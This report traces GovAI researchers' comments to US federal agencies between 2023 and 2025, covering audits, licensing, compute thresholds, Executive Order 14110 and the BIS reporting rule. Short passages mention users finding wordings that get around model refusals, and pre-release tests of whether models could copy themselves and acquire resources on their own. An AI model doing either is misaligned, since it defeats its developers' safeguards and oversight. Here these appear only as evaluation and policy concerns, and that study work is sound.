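# GovAI and US federal AI policy, 2023 to 2025

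## What is GovAI, and what did its researchers send to Washington?

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a research nonprofit, originally from Oxford, that studies how governments and companies should manage advanced artificial intelligence. From 2023, its researchers responded to US federal agencies' requests for public comment on AI and published papers on how governments should regulate the most capable models. They sent federal bodies at least eight written comments between early 2023 and the end of 2024.

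GovAI began in 2018 inside the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, and became independent in 2021, according to the *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* by Thornton, Schuett and colleagues (2023). In the foreword to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its director, Ben Garfinkel, dates the founding to ten years earlier, in about 2016.

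GovAI had no legal entity of its own when it left the university. Effective Ventures, a charity, acted as its fiscal sponsor until 2024, running much of GovAI's administration and carrying the legal responsibility. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the organisation then set up a US charity and a British company that the US charity controls. Its legal parent has been American since then, though the main office stayed in Oxford, with a move to London planned for mid-2025.

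GovAI had only a small US presence in the years when its researchers sent most of their comments. Both mid-2023 submissions mention that presence but give no details. In its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), GovAI still hoped to hire one or two policy researchers in Washington. A year later, it reported that it had spent "comparatively less time" with US policymakers during 2024. Its staff grew from about 20 to 30 that year.

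### Money and purpose

GovAI spent $3.9 million in 2023 and $6.07 million in 2024. Its largest funder was Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker whose focus areas include the potential risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,537,600 over two years for research and training, then $3 million in general support, and added $2.5 million in 2024. By July 2022, GovAI had also received over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and over $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* page. Several of these funders, as well as Effective Ventures, have roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good and treats advanced AI as one of the main dangers of the century.

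GovAI names no AI company among its donors for 2023 and 2024, but both lists include anonymous donors, and GovAI says the 2024 list is incomplete. People also move between GovAI and the industry. Of the three core staff whose departures GovAI announced in its 2023 report, two went to the AI company Anthropic; the third, Lennart Heim, went to the think tank RAND and stayed on as an adjunct fellow. GovAI acknowledged that it relied on a small number of funders and planned to hire a fundraiser in 2024 to find more. Its next report repeated the plan for 2025.

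GovAI describes its work as analysis that helps institutions decide well and training for people who want to work in the field. Answers to federal consultations are a small share of the analysis. GovAI counted over 60 research outputs between January 2023 and March 2024, but only seven items under "policy advice", one of them for the British government. Less formally, Garfinkel and Markus Anderljung, the head of policy, met policymakers in Washington in 2023, and the economist Anton Korinek gave evidence to a Senate forum on AI and the workforce. In January 2024 GovAI joined the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organisations that a federal standards agency convened.

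### How a federal consultation works

A US agency that wants outside views publishes questions in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, usually with a deadline. Anyone may answer, including foreigners. When the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for advice on AI in the winter of 2023–24, it got about 240 responses. NIST's public list of respondents includes GovAI, Google, Meta, OpenAI, a nurses' union, a group of twenty states, an English university and about a dozen anonymous writers.

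An agency's duty to the people who comment depends on the kind of notice it issued. When it proposes a binding rule, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires it to consider the comments and explain the basis of the final rule, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored a serious objection. Some subjects fall outside the act or have their own procedures. A request for information that comes before any draft rule creates no such duty, so the agency may quote the answers, borrow from them without saying so, or do nothing. The same is broadly true of drafts of voluntary guidance. Six of the eight comments in the table below went to consultations without that duty, so an agency's silence about them is little evidence of whether anyone there found them useful.

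In one such notice, the *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* of 13 April 2023, NTIA asked which policies could support audits, assessments and certifications of AI systems. The answers were to inform a report. GovAI's researchers told NTIA that the most general models needed independent auditors, while Chilson and Rinehart argued in their *Public Interest Comment* on the same notice that markets already hold software to account.

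Four federal bodies matter for this history. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is the White House science office; it advises the president and helps to set strategy. The other three belong to the Commerce Department:

- The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) is the president's principal adviser on telecommunications and information policy, a role that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) cited in its own answer on accountability. On AI it mostly writes reports and recommendations.
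- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurements, technical standards and voluntary guidance. Its AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide for organisations that build or use AI, is the best known of its documents in this field.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls and surveys the country's industrial base. Of the four bodies, it is the one whose rules on AI can bind companies.

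President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a 63-page directive on AI, on 30 October 2023, and his successor revoked it in January 2025. Its subjects included the dangers of the most powerful systems, jobs, privacy and civil rights. Many of its provisions required departments and agencies to write guidance or reports (TIME, 2023), and several of the consultations below resulted from those requirements.

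### Four terms

Developers train a *foundation model* on broad data, and they or others can then adapt it to many tasks. Thornton and colleagues limited their submission to these models, giving as examples the language models GPT-4 and Claude and the image generators Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2. They did so because hundreds of millions of people already used such models, often inside other products, so a flaw in one could spread quickly through the economy.

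A month later, in *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) focused on a smaller group of models. They defined a *frontier AI model* as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to cause severe harm to public safety and global security. Under this definition, a model may qualify before anyone has shown that it is dangerous. They conceded that a binding law would need a much more precise definition, and that the models at the frontier change from year to year. By February 2024, GovAI's researchers were using a third label, *dual-use foundation model*, because the executive order had made that the legal term for large, general models that could pose serious risks.

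*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. During training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the output. A bigger model or more data requires more operations. Compute appeals to regulators because these operations can be counted. Schuett and colleagues called compute a useful proxy for a model's performance. This is only a tendency, and two models with equal compute can differ a good deal. *Response to the RFI related to NIST's assignments under the Executive Order* (Schuett, Koessler and Anderljung, 2024) is more guarded. It describes compute as a good but imperfect proxy for a model's impact and suggests also considering how many people the model affects.

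*Licensing* means that a developer needs a regulator's permission before deploying a model, or even before developing it. It is stricter than a duty to report, under which the developer must inform the government but can proceed without its approval. The July 2023 submission raised the possibility that licensing would become necessary in the future.

### The comments

GovAI's researchers had written to NIST before the period covered here. In April 2022, about seven months before ChatGPT came out, Schuett and Anderljung (2022) sent *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*. Their main complaint was that the draft gave too little weight to unlikely but catastrophic risks. They asked NIST to restore a passage on such risks that had been in an earlier concept paper but was dropped from the draft. They also wanted NIST to treat deliberate misuse as a separate category,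 to add alignment with human values and intentions as a guiding principle, and to recommend internal audits so that companies could not adopt the framework as a box-ticking exercise. Several of these concerns return in the later comments.

The table combines the submissions themselves with the lists in GovAI's annual reports. The entry for Heim and Anderljung's 2023 comment comes from a footnote by Schuett and colleagues, who add that a confidential version is available on request. That comment concerns the export controls of October 2022, which restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The comment by Schuett, Williams and colleagues, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, is undated. It discusses a draft that NIST released on 26 July 2024, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*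 (2024), so it must be later than that. The last entry responds to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a rule the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed on 11 September 2024.

| Date | Recipient | Authors | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | BIS | Heim, Anderljung | Export controls of October 2022 on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment |
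| 12 June 2023 | NTIA | Thornton, Schuett, Anderljung, Heim | Accountability: audits and assessments of foundation models |
| 7 July 2023 | OSTP | Schuett, Anderljung, Heim, Seger | National priorities: frontier AI regulation, compute, democracy |
| 2023 | OSTP | Stafford | Testing advanced models for potential misuse by autocrats |
| 2 February 2024 | NIST | Schuett, Koessler, Anderljung | NIST's tasks under Executive Order 14110 |
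| 2024 | NIST | Murray, Schuett, Manning, Chan, Koessler, Anderljung | Draft risk-management profile for generative AI |
| 2024, after 26 July | NIST | Schuett, Williams, Buhl, Chan, Anderljung | First draft of guidance on misuse risk |
| 2024 (deadline 11 October) | BIS | Manning, Anderljung | Proposed reporting rule for advanced models and computing clusters |

GovAI's list for 2024 has no reply to two consultations that its researchers might have been expected to answer. The first was NTIA's request in early 2024 for comment on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. GovAI researchers had published a long report on the subject only months before. The second was a 2024 BIS proposal that cloud companies should verify their foreign customers' identities. No title on the list indicates a comment on that proposal. The closest item is a paper by Heim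 and Janet Egan on how customers can reach export-controlled chips through the cloud, which GovAI files under policy advice without naming a recipient. These are GovAI's own lists, and a researcher may have sent a comment privately or with another organisation. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST responsible for the misuse guidance, also released a revised draft of it for a second round of comment in January 2025, just after the year that the list covers.

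### Whose views they are

The submissions to OSTP in July 2023 and to NIST in February 2024 both include a notice on the first page that the views are "those of the authors and do not represent the views of GovAI". The NTIA submission of June 2023, *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy*, has the same sentence at the top of the web page where GovAI published it, but not in the document itself. GovAI attached a similar notice to its whole list of policy advice for 2024.

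The submissions are often labelled as if they came from the centre itself. The OSTP submission is subtitled as a response "by the Centre for the Governance of AI", a few lines above the notice that it does not represent the centre. NIST filed the February 2024 comment under "GovAI". The 2022 comment on the risk framework has "Submission by the Centre for the Governance of AI" across the top of its pages. An official who skimmed any of these could easily have taken it for the centre's position.

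The notice should still be accepted as written, and a proposal in one of these documents attributed to the people who signed it. The signatories were a small and stable group: Anderljung, who ran GovAI's policy work throughout, signed seven of the eight comments in the table, and Jonas Schuett signed five. This overlap explains much of the similarity between the comments without assuming an official GovAI position.

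## Which duties did they propose for frontier AI developers, and did they want licensing?

In mid-2023, GovAI's researchers asked the US government to require developers of the most capable models to assess risks, allow outside scrutiny and improve security. They thought licensing might become necessary later, but were unsure whether even the next generation of models would justify it.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made the fullest case for such rules in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper with 24 authors. Four authors listed GovAI as an affiliation. Eight listed an AI company or its research arm (four OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere For AI), and a ninth worked on the paper as an OpenAI contractor. The rest came mainly from universities, think tanks and a law firm. Three of the six lead authors were at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A note on the first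 page says that the people listed do not necessarily endorse every claim, and that their employers do not necessarily endorse any.

### Three problems

The argument begins with the difficulty of knowing what a model can do. Nobody can test a general model on every task it might perform. A model's overall performance improves fairly smoothly as developers add compute and data, but particular abilities, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes appeared suddenly. (The authors acknowledged that researchers dispute this.) New abilities can also emerge after release. Users discovered that a model solves problems better if they ask it to reason step by step, and customers can fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data).

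Developers also struggle to control a model once people are using it. They train it to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get around the refusals. Whether an output is harmful often depends on facts the developer cannot see, since the same persuasive text could serve a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

Finally, models can spread when a developer publishes the weights, a thief takes them, or a competitor reproduces the model. The most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 but far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than build one. Meta offered researchers access to LLaMA in February 2023, and within a week people had posted the weights on several websites. A Stanford group then spent under $600 fine-tuning LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, though later research suggested that models trained this way do not match the larger models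 they imitate.

Anderljung and colleagues concluded that rules on the use of AI in sensitive fields, such as policing or critical infrastructure, would not address some of the worst risks. Sector regulators do not oversee criminal groups, and they cannot recall a dangerous model that a developer has unknowingly released and others have copied. The researchers therefore wanted rules that apply during development, at release and afterwards. They proposed these rules as a precaution, saying that the models then in use did not appear to have capabilities that dangerous.

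### What developers would have to do

The authors said a regulatory system would need three things. The first was a set of safety standards, developed jointly by government, industry, academics and civil society. The second was a way for regulators to see what developers were doing, through reporting duties, audits and protection for whistleblowers. The third was a way to make companies comply. The options ranged from voluntary certification, which they thought insufficient on its own, through an authority that could fine companies or bar them from the market, to licensing.

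Under the proposed standards, a developer would test a model for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, meaning how reliably it does what its user or developer intends. Outside experts would check the work. The results would then determine how the developer could release the model, if at all. Anderljung and colleagues illustrated this with four levels of risk:

| Result of the assessment | Example | Consequence |
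|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions | No extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that synthesises scientific literature as well as a human but has no new insights | Careful monitoring, perhaps for 12 months, and limits on giving the weights to high-risk parties |
| Severe risk in some uses | An assistant that helps to create vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would evade them | Release with safeguards, such as identity checks on users and limits on fine-tuning |
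| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reliably reduce | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No release; protection against theft; possibly deletion |

After release, the developer would repeat a lighter version of the assessment, perhaps every three months, and tighten the safeguards if the risk had grown. A capability would count as dangerous only if it let people do significantly more harm than they could without the model. Providing instructions that anyone can already find in a library would not qualify.

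All of this relies on tests that can distinguish one row of the table from the next. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that such tests were at an early stage and still depended heavily on the evaluator's judgement.

### The plan for audits

A month earlier, on 12 June 2023, Thornton and colleagues had written to NTIA about the same weakness. They said foundation models were hard to audit because few people had the expertise, independent researchers often lacked sufficient access (especially before release), and the field had no established criteria for judging a model.

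They suggested three criteria to add to familiar ones such as fairness and accuracy:

- *Dangerous capabilities*: whether the model has, for example, strong skills in hacking or manipulation.
- *Alignment*: how far the model acts as its user or developer intends, and how well the developer's guardrails work.
- *Truthfulness*: how prone the model is to state falsehoods or to misrepresent its reasoning or its level of knowledge.

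The method would depend on what auditors already knew. They can score the model against a benchmark if one exists, and otherwise try to provoke the harmful behaviour. Before the release of GPT-4 and Claude, for instance, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, examined how far the models could copy themselves and acquire resources on their own. Failing to provoke the behaviour is some evidence of safety, but does not prove it. If auditors do not know which behaviour to look for, they need more exploratory research, such as studying the model's internal workings.

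Thornton and colleagues also worried about the auditors' incentives. They argued that a company should not have sole control over who audits it, what the auditors examine or whether they publish. To discourage box-ticking, several auditors could examine the same company independently and compare their findings. France already requires joint audits of listed companies' accounts.

Their recommendations came in two groups. The government should "immediately":

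- support standards for foundation models;
- support a secure interface through which researchers could study models, and connect it to the National AI Research Resource, a proposed public facility for AI research;
- fund tools that let outsiders examine a system without exposing its secrets;
- ensure that auditors are independent wherever the law requires an audit;
- build up regulators' knowledge through information-sharing with frontier developers.

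It should "soon":

- require developers to obtain third-party audits of their models and of their own governance, before and after release;
- ensure that risk assessments inform decisions about release;
- have the authority to prevent the release, or pause the training, of sufficiently harmful models;
- set minimum cybersecurity standards for developers.

The order is sensible, since a legal duty to hire an auditor achieves little while hardly anyone can do the job. But the authors did not say what they meant by "soon". As written, the audit duty would also have applied to every developer of a foundation model, even a university group with a small one, although an appendix recommends stricter treatment for riskier systems. Schuett and colleagues proposed similar duties in their July submission to OSTP, but only for frontier developers. They described self-regulation and civil liability as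 useful complements to these duties, but not substitutes.

### What the 98 per cent figure can show

Thornton and colleagues supported mandatory audits by citing a survey in which 98 per cent of "AI governance experts" backed third-party audits. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) had published the survey the month before as *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. All seven of the survey's authors worked at GovAI, and three also signed the NTIA submission.

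The researchers invited 92 people and received 51 responses between 26 April and 8 May 2023. They chose people for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance rather than at random. They also considered who was likely to be available and willing. They acknowledged that the list was probably biased towards experts they knew, and that those who responded may have differed from those who didn't. About half of the respondents worked at AI companies.

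Respondents rated 50 statements about what AI companies should do. Agreement was high on almost all of them, averaging 85 per cent. The authors suspected that the abstract wording raised agreement, because a respondent could endorse "third-party model audits" without considering who would pay for them or what happens when a model fails one.

About 50 people close to the field, many of them employed by the companies concerned, thought that companies should submit to outside audits. This is evidence that the industry's own experts considered audits reasonable, but it does not show that they supported a law, because the survey didn't ask about one. Respondents agreed less strongly with the statements that involved the government. On a scale from −2 to 2, third-party audits averaged 1.8, registering large training runs with a state body 1.1, and notifying a state body before release 0.9. Company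 employees gave notification before release only 0.5, but with so few respondents the difference between groups was not statistically significant.

### The position on licensing

Thornton and colleagues wanted the government to be able to halt a release. That power falls short of licensing, because a developer may go ahead unless the government intervenes.

Schuett and colleagues told OSTP that the deployment of frontier models, and "potentially even the development", may require a licence in the future. They called licensing promising and urged policymakers to consider it seriously. But they were "uncertain if it will be warranted for the next generation of frontier AI models" and thought their other proposed duties might be enough.

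In the white paper, Anderljung and colleagues also made licensing conditional. They wrote that only the highest-risk activities warrant it, and only where evidence suggests a potential for large-scale harm and other approaches appear inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 could be an excessive burden. Their executive summary omits these conditions and mentions "licensing the deployment and potentially the development of frontier AI" as one way to secure compliance. Someone who read only the summary could easily have thought that they wanted licensing immediately.

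They also described two possible kinds of licence. As with the approval of a new drug, a developer seeking a deployment licence would have to show that its model met the safety standards. A development licence would apply earlier, because a thief could steal a model, or the company could use it internally, before its release. To get one, a developer might have to protect its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before starting a new training run. The precedents they cited included the special certificates that experimental aircraft need and the federal registration of people who handle dangerous pathogens.

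### The objections

Two critiques from the summer of 2023 contain most of the arguments against licensing. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), computer scientists at Princeton, published *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* on 10 June, before the white paper appeared. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, replied directly to the white paper in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He expanded it from a critical review that Anderljung and OpenAI's Jade Leung had agreed to, and for which they had given him drafts.

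Kapoor and Narayanan argued that licensing would leave state-of-the-art AI to a handful of companies. They warned that thousands of applications that depend on the same model would share its security flaws, and that a job applicant rejected once by the model may be rejected by every employer that uses it. Howard worried more about power than market share. He argued that since nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, regulators would let the public use it only through a restricted service. People inside the licensed companies would keep the full version, and they would become extremely powerful if AI did.

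Anderljung and colleagues listed concentration of power among the possible side effects of their proposal, and suggested support for smaller developers and powers to stop companies abusing their dominance. Those measures address competition but do little about the problem Howard raised, because even a well-subsidised rival would not give the public the unrestricted model. Howard's alternative, publishing the most powerful models, would also give them to the people Anderljung and colleagues feared most. Howard accepted this because he expected the many people using AI for defence to outweigh the few attackers, though nobody could test that expectation in 2023.

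Kapoor and Narayanan questioned whether licensing was feasible. They pointed out that malicious developers would ignore a licensing law, and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability keeps falling. Training an image classifier to the same standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open language models, would cost less than $1 million to train. A licensing threshold would therefore delay the problem by "a few years" at most, after which too many developers could cross it for any government to police them.

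The white paper partly concedes this. It assumed that highly capable models would continue to need large resources, and said that if millions of people could build one, governments might do better to regulate use and strengthen defences. It also suggested lowering the compute threshold over time as training methods improve. But a lower threshold would cover more developers, which is the policing problem that Kapoor and Narayanan described. The best reply is that a few years could be valuable if governments used them to prepare, for example by having DNA-synthesis companies screen their orders, as the white paper recommends. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, has since applied the feasibility objection to international development, arguing that governments can regulate domestic uses of AI but have much less control over development at the global frontier.

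Howard made both objections, predicting that controls would fail and that they would create a dangerous elite. These predictions are in tension, because a company cannot keep a monopoly on a model that anyone can steal. Both could still come true if the rules stopped small, law-abiding developers but not thieves or hostile states.

A licensing law has to specify which models need a licence. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warns that turning a phrase like "dangerous capabilities" into a rule is not straightforward or value-neutral, and may not be technically possible in some cases. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, found the drug-approval model a poor fit in several respects, including the difficulty of defining the product. Anderljung and colleagues considered options including a threshold of 10^26 operations, which is simple and lets a developer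 know in advance whether the rules apply, but they found none of the options fully satisfactory.

Howard would have avoided the question by regulating only uses, arguing that a model does no harm until somebody uses it. But if models are as easy to steal as Howard says, security during development matters whatever the rules on use. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) later proposed regulating large AI developers as companies, instead of regulating particular models or uses.

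OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress for an agency to license the most capable systems, and Microsoft's president soon said much the same, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. Kapoor and Narayanan thought such lobbying could itself be seen as regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Howard noted that many of the white paper's authors had ties to OpenAI and Google.

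The authors disclosed those affiliations and named regulatory capture as a risk. Their remedies included independent expertise and a waiting period before officials could take industry jobs. The conflict remains despite the disclosure, because established companies can gain from a rule that burdens newcomers more than it burdens them. The argument about dangerous capabilities could still be right, and people with no stake in the companies can assess it. The submissions to NTIA and OSTP had no company co-authors, but they drew on the same ideas, and the OSTP submission relied openly on the white paper.

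Licensing could also face legal challenges in the United States. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment may give models or their outputs some protection without ruling out regulation. It adds that the government would have to define clearly when developers acquire a legal interest in their models.

### Later versions of the proposal

By January 2024 two of the lead authors had become more specific. In a Lawfare article also called *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) proposed a new federal body, possibly inside the Commerce Department, that might set binding rules, punish violations and run a licensing system. For the riskiest models they suggested a "safety case", in which the company would have to convince the regulator that its model was safe enough, rather than the regulator having to prove it dangerous. They argued that existing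 law left it unclear what officials could do if they learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

In response to the concern that regulation would entrench incumbents, they said the rules would affect only a handful of wealthy companies, because a frontier model would soon cost hundreds of millions of dollars in computing alone. They accepted that the market might still become more concentrated, and recommended subsidizing smaller developers and using antitrust law. They also said that regulators should shift their focus to how AI is used if smaller, open models came to dominate, and ease the requirements if AI proved less risky than expected. *From Principles to Rules*, a GovAI paper from July 2024, kept the same core duties: risk assessments, including tests for dangerous capabilities, and safety and security measures.

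### NTIA's report

NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), published in March 2024, drew on more than 1,440 comments. About 1,250 came from individuals, nearly half of whom were alarmed that developers were training AI on copyrighted work without consent, payment or credit. Roughly 175 came from organisations or their representatives, and almost half of those were from industry.

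The report recommends that federal agencies require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk models and systems "as needed", using new legal powers if necessary. It says some should be evaluated both before and after release. Thornton and colleagues had proposed something similar but did not limit mandatory audits to high-risk cases. The report also supports the National AI Research Resource and better access for researchers.

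NTIA found wide support for independent evaluation among commenters, so these similarities do not show that GovAI's comment had any effect. The notes to the report's introduction cite Google DeepMind, Access Now and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, among others, but not GovAI. Those notes mostly concern privacy, copyright and earlier government action, so the omission means little.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, opposed the emphasis on regulation. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), its analyst Hodan Omaar argues that American businesses should spend on AI developers and engineers, not on "more auditors and lawyers", and that voluntary frameworks adapt better to a fast-changing technology. Thornton and colleagues had told NTIA that internal checks were necessary but not enough, because a company's interests do not always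 match the public's. Neither side estimated the cost of an audit.

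## How did their work bear on Executive Order 14110?

Parts of the order's rules on computing power resemble what GovAI's researchers proposed in July 2023, but no citation connects the two. The documented use of their work is in a report that the order required. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) cites GovAI research on the risks of open-weight models but does not recommend restricting the models.

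Executive orders do not normally have footnotes, so the lack of a citation in this one is weak evidence about whether the researchers influenced it. The dates are better evidence of what they could have influenced. They wrote to OSTP almost four months before President Biden signed the order, early enough to affect its text. By the time they wrote to NIST in February 2024, they could only affect how the agency carried it out.

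### Compute: the proposals and the order

Schuett and colleagues told OSTP that compute was a promising way to govern frontier models. If officials knew who was using large amounts of it, they would know which developers mattered. Officials could also steer compute towards beneficial projects, or withhold it from a company training an excessively risky system.

The order dealt with compute in section 4.2. BIS turned the main reporting duties into a proposed rule, which it published in the Federal Register (2024). The overlap with the July 2023 proposals is partial:

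| Proposal to OSTP, July 2023 | The order and the BIS rule |
|---|---|
| Developers report training runs above a threshold (no figure given) | Developers report runs of more than 10^26 operations |
| Compute providers identify customers who make very large purchases (KYC) | Separate rules for cloud companies, aimed at foreign customers |
| "More compute, more responsibility": extra review for companies that want more compute | One reporting duty for everyone above the threshold |
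| A larger budget for BIS and a registry of advanced chips, with random checks on who is using them | No registry |

The researchers had suggested starting with a voluntary pilot in which a few leading developers would share information on their compute and test results. A developer could also give a government body direct access to the model shortly before release. The order instead made reporting a legal duty from the start.

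The legal basis for the reporting requirement was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can support national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore justified the reports largely by the military's need for safe and reliable models, while Schuett and colleagues had emphasised risks to the public. In practice the two aims called for much the same information. BIS wanted the results of tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, discover software vulnerabilities or copy itself.

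### How the reporting rule would have worked

A training run of more than 10^26 operations would have triggered a report, as would acquiring, building or coming to possess a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and fast connections between its machines.

A cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second takes 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs fall short of the theoretical maximum; at 40 per cent of it, the same run would take about 29 days. Under the cluster rule, officials would thus have learned of any facility that could produce a reportable model within weeks, even if its owner had no such run planned.

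Each quarter, a company would have emailed BIS a list of any such activities planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions about the training itself, the security of the model's weights and the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. The company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with no further activity would have had to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

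BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that reporting would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. The proposed rule would not have let BIS block a model, so it was far less restrictive than the licensing that the researchers had considered for the future.

### Did the compute proposals influence the order?

The closest match between GovAI's work and the order is the figure of 10^26. Anderljung and colleagues discussed it as a possible threshold in their July 2023 white paper on frontier regulation, and the order used the same number in October. Officials may have taken it from the paper. But 10^26 is a round number, and BIS said in September 2024 that it still exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so anyone looking for a line just above existing models might have chosen it. In addition, most of the paper's authors worked outside GovAI.

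The Federal Register notice has only four notes, and they do not settle how GovAI's work bore on the order. Three cite companies on military and security uses of AI, and the fourth cites the research group Epoch AI on the compute used for existing models.

Others had proposed similar measures. In May 2023, Microsoft called for know-your-customer (KYC) checks in AI computing in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. President Trump had told the Commerce Department in January 2021 to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers. The checks in Executive Order 14110 are closer to Trump's policy than to the GovAI researchers' proposal, which depended on the size of the purchase and not on the customer's nationality. Registering large training runs was also a familiar idea by then, and the experts in GovAI's 2023 survey had tended to support it.

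### Is compute a good threshold?

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who had each signed one of the GovAI submissions, defended the approach in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that compute tends to rise with a model's capabilities, that developers can measure it early and that outsiders can verify it. They considered it the best available first filter for identifying models that warrant notification and testing. Because compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, they said it should not determine on its own which safeguards a model needs. The order's reporting duty was consistent with this view, since developers who crossed the threshold only had to answer the government's questions.

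False alarms from a filter of this kind are tolerable because they create some paperwork for a company. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, and the strongest objections concern that risk.

NTIA warned that better algorithms and hardware may gradually make any numerical measure outdated. It gave the example of parameter count, which the order also used to define a dual-use foundation model. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed the older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, although only the larger model met the order's requirement of "tens of billions".

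Small specialised models cause a similar problem, because some tools for designing proteins or DNA are far below the general thresholds but could still help someone make a weapon. The order partly addressed this by setting a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

The order told the Commerce Department to update the thresholds, but NTIA noted the difficulty that Kapoor and Narayanan had raised about licensing: if powerful models become cheap to train, a lower threshold could cover too many developers to police. NTIA cited an industry rule of thumb that the cost of training a model of a given capability falls by three quarters each year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1.6 million in three years.

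Better training methods could also let a developer build a frontier model with fewer than 10^26 operations, which would put it below the training-run threshold. The government might still learn of the model through the cluster threshold, because BIS planned to ask anyone who reported a cluster about the models they were developing. But a developer can also rent computing power, in which case someone else might possess the cluster and report it.

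### What the researchers asked of NIST

The order gave NIST several tasks, including writing a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI and guidelines for red-teaming. In their February 2024 submission, Schuett and colleagues asked NIST to recommend that all developers of dual-use foundation models write and publish a safety policy. Publication would let researchers, regulators and the public hold a company to its own commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such policies, which Schuett and colleagues called insufficient but a step in the right direction.

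They wanted developers to base major decisions on two kinds of criteria. The first is a fixed rule, set in advance and tied to a model's test results. For example, OpenAI's policy allowed the company to deploy a model only if it rated the risk "medium" or lower. Such rules set clear limits, but a company can follow them without knowing whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The researchers therefore also wanted developers to estimate the risk itself and compare it with a limit. Their example was a developer that would deploy a model only if it raised the chance of a biological weapons attack on US soil by no more than 0.1 per cent. They pointed out that nuclear regulation combines the two approaches. Operators must follow detailed rules and keep the estimated risk of a radiation leak below 1 in 100,000 per year.

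The 0.1 per cent limit is hard to apply because the submission does not specify a time period, or whether the increase is relative or absolute. If the chance of an attack were 1 per cent a year, a relative increase of 0.1 per cent would raise it to 1.001 per cent, while an increase of 0.1 percentage points would raise it to 1.1 per cent, adding a hundred times as much risk.

Even with a precise definition, a developer would have to estimate how many people want to carry out such an attack, how many of them would use the model, how much it would help them and how likely they would then be to succeed. If each of the four estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, their product could be wrong by a factor of 81. Experience would not correct the error quickly, because an extra 0.1 percentage points of risk a year amounts to one additional attack every thousand years on average. Developers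 also lack the kind of failure records that nuclear engineers have for pumps and valves.

The risks also add up across developers, so ten developers could each stay within the limit and together raise the risk by about ten times the amount allowed for one.

Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that such estimates are difficult and that the methods are still being developed, but expected the estimates to be informative anyway. They suggested starting with broad ranges for likelihood and impact, as the British government does in its National Risk Register, or with structured surveys of experts. This is a reasonable argument for making the estimates, but a less convincing one for using a precise number to decide whether to release a model.

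In the rest of the submission, the researchers asked for outside scrutiny, monitoring after release and reports of safety incidents, with lighter requirements for less risky models. To help people recognise AI-generated images and audio, they favoured watermarks hidden in the content over labels in a file's metadata, which a screenshot removes. They also advised NIST to coordinate with European standard-setters, because developers might find it cheaper to sell a single EU-compliant product worldwide.

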